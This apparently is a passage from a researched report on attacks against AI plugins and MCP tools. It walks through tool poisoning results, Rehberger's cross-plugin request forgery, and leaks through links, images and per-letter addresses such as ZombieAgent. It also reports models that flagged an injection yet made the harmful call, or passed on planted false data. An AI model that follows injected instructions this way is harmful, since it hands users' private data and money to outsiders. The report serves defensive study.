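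Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the instruction, not because it recognized it as malicious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. The most successful attacks changed a detail of something the user wanted, as in the email example, and worked 46.7% of the time.

*MCPTox* concluded that more capable models are often easier to exploit because they are better at following instructions, but the evidence for this is mixed. Turning on reasoning raised the rate of successful attacks on Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%, and also raised it for the other Qwen3 models. But model size had no consistent effect. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was harder to exploit than the 8-billion-parameter version, and the largest was harder than the 32-billion-parameter version.

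*When the Manual Lies* (2026) reported higher rates. It ran each of 32 test cases five times on eight models. Poisoned descriptions got DeepSeek V3 to leak sensitive information in 80% of attempts, Claude 4 Sonnet in 82% and GPT-4o in 100%. GPT-4o also completed the user's own task every time, so the user would have had no reason to suspect anything. The study came out in May 2026, but all these models date from 2025 or earlier.

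The most useful evidence on newer models comes from Shaikh and Montaruli's *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026). In July 2026 they ran 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 software setups. Each setup had a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a hostile server, and a planted secret. A separate server stood in for the attacker's and logged everything it received. Excluding errors and combinations that could not run, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded.

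| Developer | Successful attacks, by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.5%; Haiku 4.5, 12.5%; Sonnet 5, 1.9%; Opus 4.8, 1.5%; Fable 5, 0.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS-120B, 38.1%; GPT-5.5, 12.4% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B, 4.1% |
| DeepSeek | R1, 3.6%; V3.2, 44.0% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B, 34.3%; Mistral Large 3, 43.7% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5, 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout, 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick, 44.1% |
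| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B, 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro, 49.7% |

"Success" covers three outcomes. In 255 tests, or 2.8% of the total, the planted secret reached the attacker's server. In another 487, the model contacted that server without delivering the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the model made a harmful call but the server logged nothing. Most of those calls went to the hostile plugin's own tools, which only recorded them for the experiment, but a real attacker's tools would have kept whatever they received. The true rate of theft is therefore between 2.8% and 22.9%.

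Anthropic's newer models resist these attacks better than its older ones. About one attack in fifty succeeded against Sonnet 5, compared with one in seven against Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 tests and cited the poisoned description, a much higher refusal rate than those in *MCPTox*. But Mistral's Large 3 followed the malicious instructions twice as often as the older Large 2, so a model's release date doesn't reliably indicate how safe it is.

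Rates from different studies are also hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 followed the malicious instructions in 70.9% of the *MCPTox* cases but only 3.6% of Shaikh and Montaruli's. *MCPTox* recorded which calls a model proposed, while the later study ran the calls, and the two used different attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't check how well each model performed without an attack, so R1's low figure might only mean that it was bad at using tools. They also warned that their attacks came from published research, which newer models may have seen in training. New attacks could succeed more often.

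A model can recognise an attack and still carry it out. Sonnet 5 failed ten tests, and in four of them it told the user that the description contained a prompt injection, then made the harmful call anyway. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported on tests in which agents that had refused to hand over data sometimes handed it over when a hostile server split its instructions across several channels.

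The setups made much less difference than the models. In nine of the twelve setups, between 23% and 26% of attacks succeeded, and none of the twelve deliberately checked tool descriptions for instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about such weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain's developers answered that their library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft replied that the attacker would already have to control an MCP server, and that its documentation describes those servers as trusted. The maintainers of MCP's own software kit left it to the platform to review tool calls. Each answer is defensible on its own terms, but together they leave only the model to check the descriptions.

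### Getting the model to choose the plugin

A plugin that steals the data sent to it must first attract requests. Expedia's "ALWAYS" had shown that a tool description could do this, and researchers have since automated the writing of such descriptions. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, assumed an attacker who knows the kind of task but cannot see the victim's model or its other tools. Their program, ToolHijacker, therefore uses a substitute model. It writes one part of the description to get the tool onto the shortlist that a search program draws up for the model, and revises another part until the substitute model picks the tool from that list.

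The attack was tested on eight models from 2024 or earlier, with seven tasks and 100 wordings of each. The models picked the malicious tool 70% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o picked it in 85% of requests even when the library contained 9,650 legitimate tools. With a smaller library, a description that simply ordered GPT-4o to choose the tool succeeded only 4% of the time, mainly because the tool rarely made the shortlist.

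*ToolTweak* (2025) found a weaker effect with a simpler method, which rewrites a tool's name and description to make it more appealing. A random choice would have picked the promoted tool 20% of the time, but DeepSeek's model chose it about 60% of the time, and Google's and Meta's chose it 20% to 40% of the time. The gains are large enough to interest honest companies that want more customers, so it is hard to tell a thief's description from ordinary marketing.

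Better models may not prevent attacks that replace a legitimate tool with a malicious one. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared how older and newer models handled tools that web pages offer to agents. Persuasive wording worked less often on the newer models, but replacing a tool worked almost as well as it had on the older ones, provided the swap happened before the agent first called the real tool. A model can learn to distrust a tool description that asks for an SSH key, but it has much less evidence of an attack when a fake tool has a normal description.

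### Does the risk reach 92% with ten servers?

Each additional plugin is another party the user has to trust. In July 2025, Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, from the security company Pynt, rated 9% of single MCP servers as high-risk, along with 52% of combinations of three and 92% of combinations of ten. Pynt's press release (2025) called the 9% an "exploitation risk". VentureBeat then wrote that ten plugins create a 92% probability of exploitation.

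If each server independently had a 9% chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous server among ten would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%, but Pynt was counting something else. According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Yosef checked whether each server took in content from untrusted sources, such as emails or web pages, and whether it could do something powerful, such as run code, open files or call other services. He found that 13% of the servers met the first condition, 72% met the second, and 9% met both and so counted as high-risk.

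Two servers that are harmless separately can be high-risk together if one reads web pages and the other runs code. This is why the risk rises faster than 61%. For *n* servers picked at random, the chance that the set can both take in untrusted content and do something powerful is 1 − *a*ⁿ − *b*ⁿ + *c*ⁿ. Here *a* is the share of servers that take in no untrusted content, *b* is the share that can do nothing powerful, and *c* is the share that can do neither. The last term adds back the sets in which no server can do either, because *a*ⁿ and *b*ⁿ both count them.

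With the published shares, *a* is 0.87, *b* is 0.28 and *c* is 0.24, which gives 75% for ten servers, still well short of 92%. DeepLearning.AI noted that Yosef had not disclosed his formula. But this formula reproduces his figures exactly if the three percentages describe separate groups, with 13% of servers only taking in untrusted content, 72% only doing powerful things and another 9% doing both. In that case *a* is 0.78, *b* is 0.19 and *c* is 0.06.

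| Servers | Pynt's figure | Independent 9% risks | Formula, overlapping shares | Formula, separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 75% | 92% |

A match at every point is unlikely to be a coincidence, so Pynt probably got its numbers this way. The match doesn't show whether the groups really were separate. Pynt's press release says that 72% of servers "exposed at least one sensitive capability", which should include the 9% that did both. If it does, the figure for ten servers is too high, and 75% would be closer.

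Either way, the percentage is the chance that ten randomly chosen servers include the capabilities needed for an attack. It doesn't account for whether anyone attacks or whether the model would follow the attacker's instructions, so VentureBeat is wrong to call it the "probability of exploitation". People also don't choose their plugins at random. A high-risk combination doesn't need a hostile plugin. A mail reader and a tool for running code are enough, even if neither is malicious, and Pynt reported live cases in which a single crafted email or Slack message caused code to run with nobody involved. Yosef is right that reviewing plugins one at a time misses the danger of combining them, as the weather server shows.

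## How can an outsider steal data through an honest plugin?

An outsider can steal data without writing a plugin or persuading anyone to install one. In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text on a web page could make two honest ChatGPT plugins leak a user's email.

### From a web page to the mailbox

Rehberger first noticed the problem when ChatGPT used Expedia's plugin to start a flight search he had not requested. He had asked ChatGPT to open a web page, and the page contained instructions to run the search. An unwanted search does little harm, so he looked for a plugin with access to something valuable and chose the one from Zapier, a service that links other programs. Once a user had granted access through OAuth, ChatGPT could use Zapier to read mail, files and Slack messages.

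He explained the attack in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on his blog Embrace The Red. The victim has enabled Zapier's plugin and WebPilot, which fetches web pages.

1. The user asks ChatGPT about a web page, and ChatGPT calls WebPilot.
2. WebPilot returns the text of the page, which includes the attacker's instructions to the model.
3. The model follows them and asks Zapier's plugin for the user's latest email.
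4. Zapier returns the email, because the user has allowed ChatGPT to read it.
5. The model summarises the email in 20 words and adds the summary to the end of an address on the attacker's server.
6. The model has WebPilot open that address, and the attacker finds the summary in the server's log.

Anyone who can add text to the page, such as a commenter, could plant the instructions. Rehberger's instructions also discouraged the model from showing the page's contents or asking for permission. His version displayed a message that the injection had worked, which a real attacker would leave out.

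Both plugins did what their developers intended. WebPilot received two ordinary requests for web pages, and a program the user had authorised sent Zapier an ordinary request for mail. Neither developer could see all of these requests. The model was the confused deputy, because it had the user's permission to read mail and used that permission for an outsider.

Zapier responded quickly by requiring an authenticated confirmation. Rehberger pointed out that a simple confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because the attacker could have instructed ChatGPT to open it.

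### Cross-plugin request forgery

Rehberger named the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after a browser attack called cross-site request forgery. In the browser version, a hostile page quietly makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site or device. Rehberger's example is a page that changes the firewall settings on the visitor's home router. If the visitor is logged in to the other site, the browser may attach the login automatically, and the site treats the request as genuine.

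Browsers normally stop the hostile page from reading the other site's reply. The attacker can change a setting or start a payment but can't see the account balance, so web developers concentrate on protecting requests that change something. That isn't enough with a language model, because Zapier's reply goes into the same context as the attacker's instructions, and the model can pass it on. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, Rehberger therefore warned that requests to read data are vulnerable too. An attacker may still be able to steal data through a plugin that can read a mailbox but can't send or delete anything.

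As a standard defence against the browser attack, websites also put a secret value in their forms and reject requests without it, since a hostile page can't read the value. A plugin can't use this method to tell forged requests from real ones, because the model makes both.

### Chat with Code

Zapier's fix protected only Zapier's users. To see how many other plugins might be exposed, Rehberger downloaded the descriptions of all 445 plugins in ChatGPT's store. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports that 51 of them, about 11%, used OAuth. He reasoned that a plugin with OAuth probably acts in the user's name and may reach personal data. Iqbal and colleagues had flagged a similar share, 10%, as a risk to users' accounts. Rehberger's count shows which plugins are worth checking, but he tested only a few of the 51 and found several vulnerable.

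Chat with Code, one of the vulnerable plugins, let ChatGPT work with a user's GitHub projects. Rehberger built a web page that made ChatGPT use this plugin to switch all of a user's private projects to public. Such an attack doesn't need to send the code to the attacker's server, because anybody can then read it on GitHub.

OpenAI's rules at the time said it would reject plugins that acted without asking the user to confirm, but Chat with Code was in the store anyway. Rehberger had contacted OpenAI about these problems at least four times, with little or no response, and some plugin developers had not answered his emails either. Then a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue by itself, apparently by accident, with Chat with Code and a page-reading plugin enabled. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and OpenAI removed Chat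 with Code within hours for breaking the confirmation rule. According to Embrace The Red, other vulnerable plugins stayed in the store.

Rehberger thought the platform should solve the problem, because otherwise every plugin developer would have to. He proposed that one plugin should not be able to trigger another by default, and that ChatGPT should show users which plugin it was about to call and what data it would send.

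### Three ways out

An attacker who controls the model still has to get the data to a server. A web address can carry data, so any feature that opens an address chosen by the model could be used to send the data out.

In Rehberger's attack, the data left through a plugin's request. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* reproduced the attack chain in 2025 with a company assistant. The researchers hid instructions in a blog post, and when the assistant summarised the post, it looked up a secret in the company's internal documents and sent it out through the same web search tool. Other tools that seem only to read data can also send it. Notion, a note-taking service, released new agents in September 2025 with a search function that accepted web addresses as well as search terms. According to Willison's posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”, the researcher Abi Raghuram showed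 that a PDF with hidden text could make the agent use this function on an address containing a list of clients.

A model can also leak data through a link, though this is slower because the user usually has to click it. The model puts the data in the link's address and displays harmless text. But Slack and Discord fetch a link as soon as someone posts it, to show a title and picture, so a chatbot that posts a link there can leak data immediately. Willison (2024) passed on Rehberger's advice that developers can turn off these previews for messages their own apps post to Slack.

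*Silent Egress* (2026) measured how well attacks through automatic previews worked in a local test system. The agent made the unwanted request about 89% of the time, while its answer to the user looked normal, so checks of the answer's text missed 95% of the successful attacks. The attacks were easier to detect in the network traffic. But an attacker could get past a filter that examines each request separately by splitting a secret across several requests, though this worked less reliably.

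The third way to get data out is through an image. To display a picture from another website, a chat program has to request it, and the picture's address can contain the user's data. This works without the user clicking on anything or the model calling a tool. The picture may be a single pixel, and it can also appear outside the chat, such as in an email. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. When the user opened such an email, loading its images could send out download links for the user's private files.

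### From "won't fix" to a partial fix

The developer Roman Samoilenko published an attack on ChatGPT that uses an image in April 2023. In the version that Willison (2023) describes in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, a website adds hidden instructions to whatever a visitor copies from it. If the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT, the answer includes a tiny image whose address contains data from the chat.

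Rehberger reported the image problem to OpenAI on April 9, 2023, and OpenAI marked it "won't fix". Microsoft and Anthropic addressed the data leaks he reported in their products, according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*.

OpenAI changed its position in December. Rehberger had demonstrated the attack live, using a custom GPT that sent a consenting volunteer's conversation to his server. The next morning he found that OpenAI had added a partial defence, which he described in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. ChatGPT's web version now checked an image's address with an OpenAI server before showing the image. Blocking all images from outside sites would have been simpler and stricter. Willison (2023) called the check "half-baked". The iPhone app didn't have it yet, and he expected attackers to find ways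 of hiding data that it would miss.

In December 2024, the security company Tenable told OpenAI about a way around the check. The advisory it later published still listed no solution (Tenable, 2025). Rehberger had independently found a similar weakness.

### Files in connected accounts

By 2025 ChatGPT's connectors gave it access to users' stored files, so a successful injection could take much more than the current conversation. *AgentFlayer*, from the security company Zenity, demonstrated this with a document that contained instructions in tiny white text. When a user uploaded the document and asked for a summary, ChatGPT instead searched the user's Google Drive for API keys and put them in the address of an image.

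The first attempt failed because OpenAI's check rejected the researchers' server. But the check accepted addresses at Microsoft's cloud-storage service, where any customer can store an image and log requests for it. The researchers moved their image there, and the keys arrived in their log. Zenity calls this a "0-click" attack. The user has to upload the document, but doesn't have to click or approve anything after that.

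The check failed because it treated everyone who can use a reputable website as trustworthy. Other companies have made similar mistakes. Willison covers the cases at Salesforce and Google and in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24052* and Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* describe two flaws in Claude Code.

| Product | What the list of trusted sites allowed | How an attacker could use it |
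|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce | A domain whose registration had expired | Register the domain |
| Google Antigravity | A service that records web requests | Read the recorded requests |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's own API | Have the agent upload files to the attacker's account |
| Claude Code before version 1.0.111 | Any domain that started with a trusted name | Register a longer, look-alike name |
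| Claude Code from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163 | Every page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | Publish a page there |

Salesforce corrected its list and stopped its agents from producing links to untrusted sites. Anthropic corrected the look-alike names in version 1.0.111. Google said in November 2025 that data theft from Antigravity, its programming tool, was a known issue it was working on, so new reports of it did not qualify for a reward.

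Companies have also disagreed about whether such leaks count as security flaws. In October 2025 Rehberger showed that Claude could upload a user's data to an attacker. Anthropic at first dismissed the report as a matter of "model safety", outside its programme for reporting vulnerabilities. Anthropic accepted the finding on October 30, after public discussion, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*.

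### ZombieAgent

OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it had received them. Earlier attackers had given ChatGPT the beginning of an address and told it to add the stolen data.

The security company Radware found a way around this rule and described it in *ZombieAgent*. The attack began when the user asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail and it read the inbox. A malicious email there contained a set of complete web addresses, each standing for one letter or digit, and instructions for ChatGPT to open them in the order that spelled out the secret. ChatGPT never changed an address, so every request complied with the rule, but the attacker could read the secret from the order of the requests. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer had no suspicious connection to block.

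Radware also made the theft continue in later conversations by using ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries information from one chat to the next. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory after a connector in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and then a connector. A malicious file that the user shared just once could therefore make ChatGPT remember to read a particular email from the attacker before every answer. In another test, Radware altered the medical history in a user's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

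Radware reported the attack on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. Radware, which sells protection against such attacks, claims a 100% success rate for an improved version but doesn't say how many trials it ran. However, OpenAI's bug-reporting contractor reproduced the attack.

### OpenAI's current rule

In January 2026, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* described an approach that no longer relies on a website's reputation. One reason is that many reputable sites automatically redirect visitors elsewhere. Another is that a strict list of approved sites would produce so many warnings that users would learn to ignore them.

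ChatGPT now looks up the exact address in an index of public web pages. A program builds the index by crawling the web like a search engine, without access to anyone's conversations. If the address is in the index, ChatGPT can load the page or image automatically. Otherwise it tries another source or shows the user a warning. An address ending in someone's API keys should not be in the index, so the rule addresses the weakness that Zenity exploited. It is less effective against ZombieAgent, which carried the private information in the order of the requests rather than in any one address.

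OpenAI guarantees only that private data won't leak quietly through a web address, not that a page is truthful or free of malicious instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that most attempts OpenAI knows of fail earlier because the model refuses. But an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in tests with a particular user request. OpenAI uses the same link protection in its Atlas browser and ChatGPT's deep research, and it runs ChatGPT apps in a sandbox that looks for unexpected communication.

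The best recent evidence that this combination works comes from *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), which tested whether attacks could make agents disclose a secret they were instructed to protect. When the researchers presented the theft as part of the user's task, some attacks succeeded every time against a model accessed directly through OpenAI's API, but none succeeded in 48 valid trials against the ChatGPT product. The paper doesn't say which defence was responsible, because the researchers couldn't see inside ChatGPT. If the 48 trials were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 6% at the 95% confidence level.

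The study also found that telling a model to keep a secret makes little difference. Without that instruction, the success rate of the disguised attacks rose from 31.9% to 38.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

Willison welcomed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode but thought its existence implied that the default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was for people at higher risk rather than everyone, because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

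### Which addresses may Claude open?

Anthropic put a similar restriction on its web fetch tool, which lets Claude read web pages, when it released the tool to developers in September 2025. Claude could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, not ones it had composed itself. The rule accepted addresses from search results, some other tools and pages that Claude had already fetched, although Willison (2025) had initially hoped it would accept only addresses that the user had typed.

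*The Memory Heist* (Paul 2026), published in July, describes how the programmer Ayush Paul stole his own data from Claude's ordinary chat app by exploiting its permission to follow links from fetched pages. The app keeps a summary of what it knows about the user and can search old conversations, so it had plenty of private information. Each page of Paul's website had a link for every letter, so Claude could spell out a word by following one link after another. As in ZombieAgent, the attacker supplied all the addresses and learned the secret from which ones the model requested.

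He still had to get Claude to do it. Simple instructions were unreliable, and Claude treated some of his cover stories as suspicious. He succeeded with a fake coffee-shop site that appeared to use Cloudflare, a company that many real websites pay to block automated visitors. He wrote on the page that AI assistants had to identify their users before entering. Claude gave away Paul's name, his employer and his hometown, a common answer to security questions. The site showed this page only to Claude, so a person checking the address would have seen nothing odd. Paul demonstrated the attack on his own account and didn't report how often it worked.

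Anthropic paid no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that by July 15 the company had closed the loophole by stopping Claude from following links on pages it had fetched. The drawback is that Claude can't click through an unfamiliar website without help from the user or a search engine.

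The rule is looser for developers who build their own products on Claude. On October 7, 2026, Anthropic introduced a rule for which web addresses agents can open in Managed Agents, its service for running agents on its own servers. According to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), these agents may open addresses from pages they fetched earlier. Paul exploited the same permission in the chat app. Since October 20, an organisation's administrators have been able to turn web fetching off or limit it to certain sites.

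Anthropic's API has the same default. *Web fetch tool*, an earlier version of the documentation, acknowledged a "residual risk" and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. The November 2026 version, also published in Chinese as *網頁擷取工具*, describes two further protections. The tool refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or API key, unless the user or developer supplied it. That should stop a crude theft, but a link that stands for a single letter doesn't look like a password. Developers can also choose which sources of addresses to accept, but they must exclude links from fetched pages themselves to match the chat app's protection against Paul's attack.

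## How can a flight-booking plugin lead its users to a scam?

A hostile plugin can harm its users without stealing any data, by giving the model a false answer to pass on. In a 2023 OWASP scenario, a flight-search plugin's fake links lead users to scams. This scenario is hypothetical, though OWASP identified two of the six others it listed as real events.

Nobody appears to have documented a real case since. That is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a victim would probably complain to their bank about a fake travel site and might not mention that a plugin had supplied the link.

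The closest real cases come from AI search. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reported that Google's AI answers were presenting scammers' phone numbers as the official customer service lines of major travel companies. The scammers had broken into the websites of universities, charities and government bodies and published PDF files there for Google's crawler to find without the sites' administrators noticing.

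One traveller, Marcia Hannon, wanted to change a group's flights with Swiss International Air Lines and called a number that Google displayed. The man who answered had her sign a card authorisation form with the airline's logo. A merchant with no connection to Swiss then tried to charge her card $4,500, but American Express flagged the charge as suspicious and did not approve it. Couch-Friedman doesn't say whether the number came from an AI answer or from Google's ordinary results.

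A dishonest plugin developer could imitate many existing fake travel sites. BforeAI's *Commercial Airline Industry Sees Sustained Scam and Impersonation Activity in 2026* (2026) counted 1,799 suspicious web domains aimed at more than 35 airline brands in the last four months of 2025. BforeAI sells protection against such sites, and not every suspicious domain is fraudulent.

### A fare of $149

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday, and the model calls a malicious plugin, perhaps because its tool description is worded as forcefully as Expedia's was. The plugin's server finds three real fares, at $212, $228 and $240. It adds a fake $149 fare under the name of an airline that flies the route, with a link to a payment page that the plugin's author controls.

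The model correctly puts the $149 fare first because it is the lowest of the four, and a more capable model would do the same. The invented fare is $63, or 30%, below the cheapest real one, which is low enough to attract the user but not to look absurd. The plugin's reply contains no instructions to the model, so software that looks for prompt injection has nothing to find. The real fares make the fake one more convincing, since a user who checks the $212 fare with the airline will find that it exists.

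| Step | Missing check | Cues on an ordinary travel website |
|---|---|---|
| The server returns four fares | Nobody compares them with the airlines' own prices | The name of the site, which the user can look up |
| The model ranks the fares | The model has no independent price for the $149 flight | A full page of results, where one very low fare stands out |
| The platform shows the answer | Nobody confirms that the link leads to a genuine seller | The site's design, spelling and contact details |
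| The user clicks the link | The browser blocks only sites that it recognises as dangerous | An address that the user typed or had visited before |
| The user pays | Nobody confirms with the airline that the seat exists | The same seller's name from the search to the payment page |

ChatGPT's check on web addresses is there to prevent data leaks, not to spot dishonest sellers.

When the user clicks, the browser's address bar appears for the first time, and a careful person could still notice that the address isn't the airline's. But the user has just asked for a flight and expects a payment page. The Associated Press story *Travel scams are getting harder to spot. Here's how to stay safe* (Morga, 2026) quotes a scam expert at the security company Norton as saying that "the most dangerous scams don't look suspicious; they look expected."

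The same story describes criminals who trick hotel staff into revealing their passwords, look up real reservations, and then write to guests with the correct dates and prices. A booking plugin could do something similar without breaking into anything, because it receives the cities and dates as part of the request and can display them on its payment page.

Browsers can't be relied on to block the page either. Google Safe Browsing, a widely used blocklist, flags fewer than one in five phishing sites and takes 4.5 days on average to do so, according to research cited in *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

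The bank is then the only remaining safeguard. American Express stopped the $4,500 charge in Hannon's case, but a $149 charge would probably attract less attention because it is an ordinary price for a flight. If the scammer also sends a convincing confirmation, the traveller may not discover the fraud until check-in.

A second flight plugin would help somewhat. If it returned only the three real fares, the model could tell the user that only one plugin had listed the $149 fare. But people compare travel sites because one may have a lower price, so the model couldn't dismiss the fare for that reason alone.

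### Logins, copied brands and commissions

The plugin could also ask for a password instead of a payment. It might return only the three real fares but describe the $212 one as a members' price, with a link to a copy of the airline's login page. Many legitimate plugins ask users to sign in to another company's service, so the request wouldn't seem strange.

An outsider can show users a scam link without having a plugin. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) describes ChatGPhish, an attack that the security company Permiso disclosed in May 2026. The attacker hides content in a web page, and when a user asks ChatGPT to summarise the page, the answer can include phishing links, fake warnings or malicious QR codes. These appear in ChatGPT's own window, without the signs that might give away a phishing email.

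A scammer could also copy a well-known travel brand, which is a form of squatting. Criminals have already done something similar with software for programmers. OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes imitation MCP servers that stole login details. Researchers observed that attack over four months.

An imitation website doesn't have to be very good to fool a model. In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a website about an invented species and, three weeks later, an imitation with some of the facts reversed. They added "(Official Website)" to the imitation's title and stated on it that the original site was untrustworthy. Then they asked about the species on Perplexity, an AI search service, using eight different models. All eight treated the imitation as authentic and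 warned against the original. Because the species was invented, the models had no earlier knowledge of it to help them. They would probably do better with a famous airline, but a small or new travel company might be almost as easy to impersonate.

A plugin can also cheat its users with real flights. Suppose its developer earns a commission of $2 on the $212 fare, $14 on the $228 fare and $9 on the $240 fare. If the plugin leaves out the $212 flight, a model looking for the lowest price will name $228 as the cheapest fare. Just listing the $228 flight first wouldn't work, because the model can compare the prices. The user gets a genuine ticket and has no obvious reason to complain, but pays $16 more than necessary, and the developer earns an extra $12.

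The order of the list matters more when the request is vague. If the user asks for "a good flight", the model may give weight to the plugin's ranking or to a label such as "best value". Ordinary travel sites earn commissions too, but their visitors can usually sort the results by price themselves.

### How readily models repeat false data

All these tricks depend on the model repeating what the plugin returns. Zhao, Khazanchi and colleagues measured this early on in *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models* (2024). They altered replies from a weather service, Wikipedia and a news service before passing them to GPT-3.5-turbo or Google's Gemini. They deleted a key detail, such as a date or a place, replaced it with a false one, or inserted something false while leaving the original in place, for example by putting the word "no" before a date in a Wikipedia article.

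| Service | Deletion succeeded | Insertion succeeded | Substitution succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 87–100% | 57–79% | 90–93% |
| Wikipedia | 56–71% | 30–34% | 64–74% |
| News | 81–92% | 8–12% | 70–84% |

The high rates for deletion are unsurprising, since a model can hardly report a date it never received. Insertion worked less well, probably because the model could still find the true answer. The $149 fare is also an insertion, but the low rates for news are little reassurance here, because a false name in a news story contradicts the correct one, whereas four different fares can all be genuine.

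Some changes were too absurd to work. When Zhao and colleagues changed the typical age for a midlife crisis from "40 to 60" to "1 to 60", the model still answered 40 to 60. They suggested that a model that would ignore a random temperature might accept one that is only a few degrees off. Likewise, a model would be more likely to accept a false fare of $149 than one of $9.

Both models are now obsolete, but newer ones still repeat false data. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 418 factual questions, with a wrong answer planted in the web search results. When the wrong answer was plausible, such as the name of a former German chancellor in place of the current one, the models repeated it 68% of the time, with rates from 41% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83% for GPT-5.4 nano. They repeated made-up names and implausible numbers 37% of the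 time, and answers unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, 13% of the time.

Four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) repeated plausible wrong answers about half the time on a smaller set of questions.

Gaps in the models' knowledge explain only part of this. The 14 models switched to the plausible wrong answer 56% of the time even on questions they had answered correctly without searching. The four stronger models did so 33% to 40% of the time. For example, all 14 first answered correctly that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

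Models were more easily misled about facts that change quickly. This puts travellers at risk, because fares change constantly and a model's training data can't include current prices.

Yang and colleagues found cases where a model questioned the search result in its reasoning, and even wrote down the correct answer, but then gave the user the false one without a warning.

False data can also pass a check. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) found this with agents that analyse tables. Some of the false replies swapped the labels in a ranking, so one store's revenue appeared next to another store's name. A travel plugin could similarly list a low fare next to a better airline's name. With correct data, an OpenAI model completed at least 92% of the 118 tasks, but false replies reduced its success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent software.

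Running the task again helped when only the first reply was false, because the agent could then read the original table. When later replies could also be false, agents sometimes kept a wrong answer even after checking it. A hostile flight plugin can falsify every reply, so the model needs to check a fare against another source rather than ask the plugin to confirm it.

People may not catch the mistake either. In the experiments in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), participants relied too much on a model's answers when it was wrong, though coloured highlighting helped them spot errors. In the flight example, the highlighting would have to flag the $149 fare, but nothing in particular would prompt the model to flag it.

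### Bad links from web search

A user with no travel plugin installed can reach a fake booking site through the platform's own web search. In the main part of their study, Luo and colleagues tested seven AI search products, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. They had a model write search queries based on the contents of 100 websites known to be malicious. Of the responses, 47% included a malicious link, and 34% cited one in the answer itself without a warning.

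The researchers designed the queries to match malicious sites, so these rates don't apply to everyday searches and are more useful for comparing products. With keyword queries, Grok cited a malicious site without a warning in 41 of 100 answers. ChatGPT Search found about three malicious addresses per query, more than most of the others, but left most of them out of its answers. When the researchers asked full questions instead of typing keywords, the number of ChatGPT Search responses with no malicious link rose from 39 to 60 out of 100.

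Some malicious sites had at first appeared only in the list of sources, which users rarely open. When the researchers pasted the addresses of these sites into the products, Grok cited 48 of 49 in the answer, with or without a warning. Someone who pastes in a suspicious link to find out more could therefore get a summary of what the scammer wrote there.

In a later comparison, all seven AI products returned malicious links for fewer queries than Google or Bing did. The comparison may make the AI products look safer than they were, because Luo and colleagues had already reported the malicious addresses they found to the products' makers, which had begun to make improvements. The tests date from early 2025, and the products have changed since.

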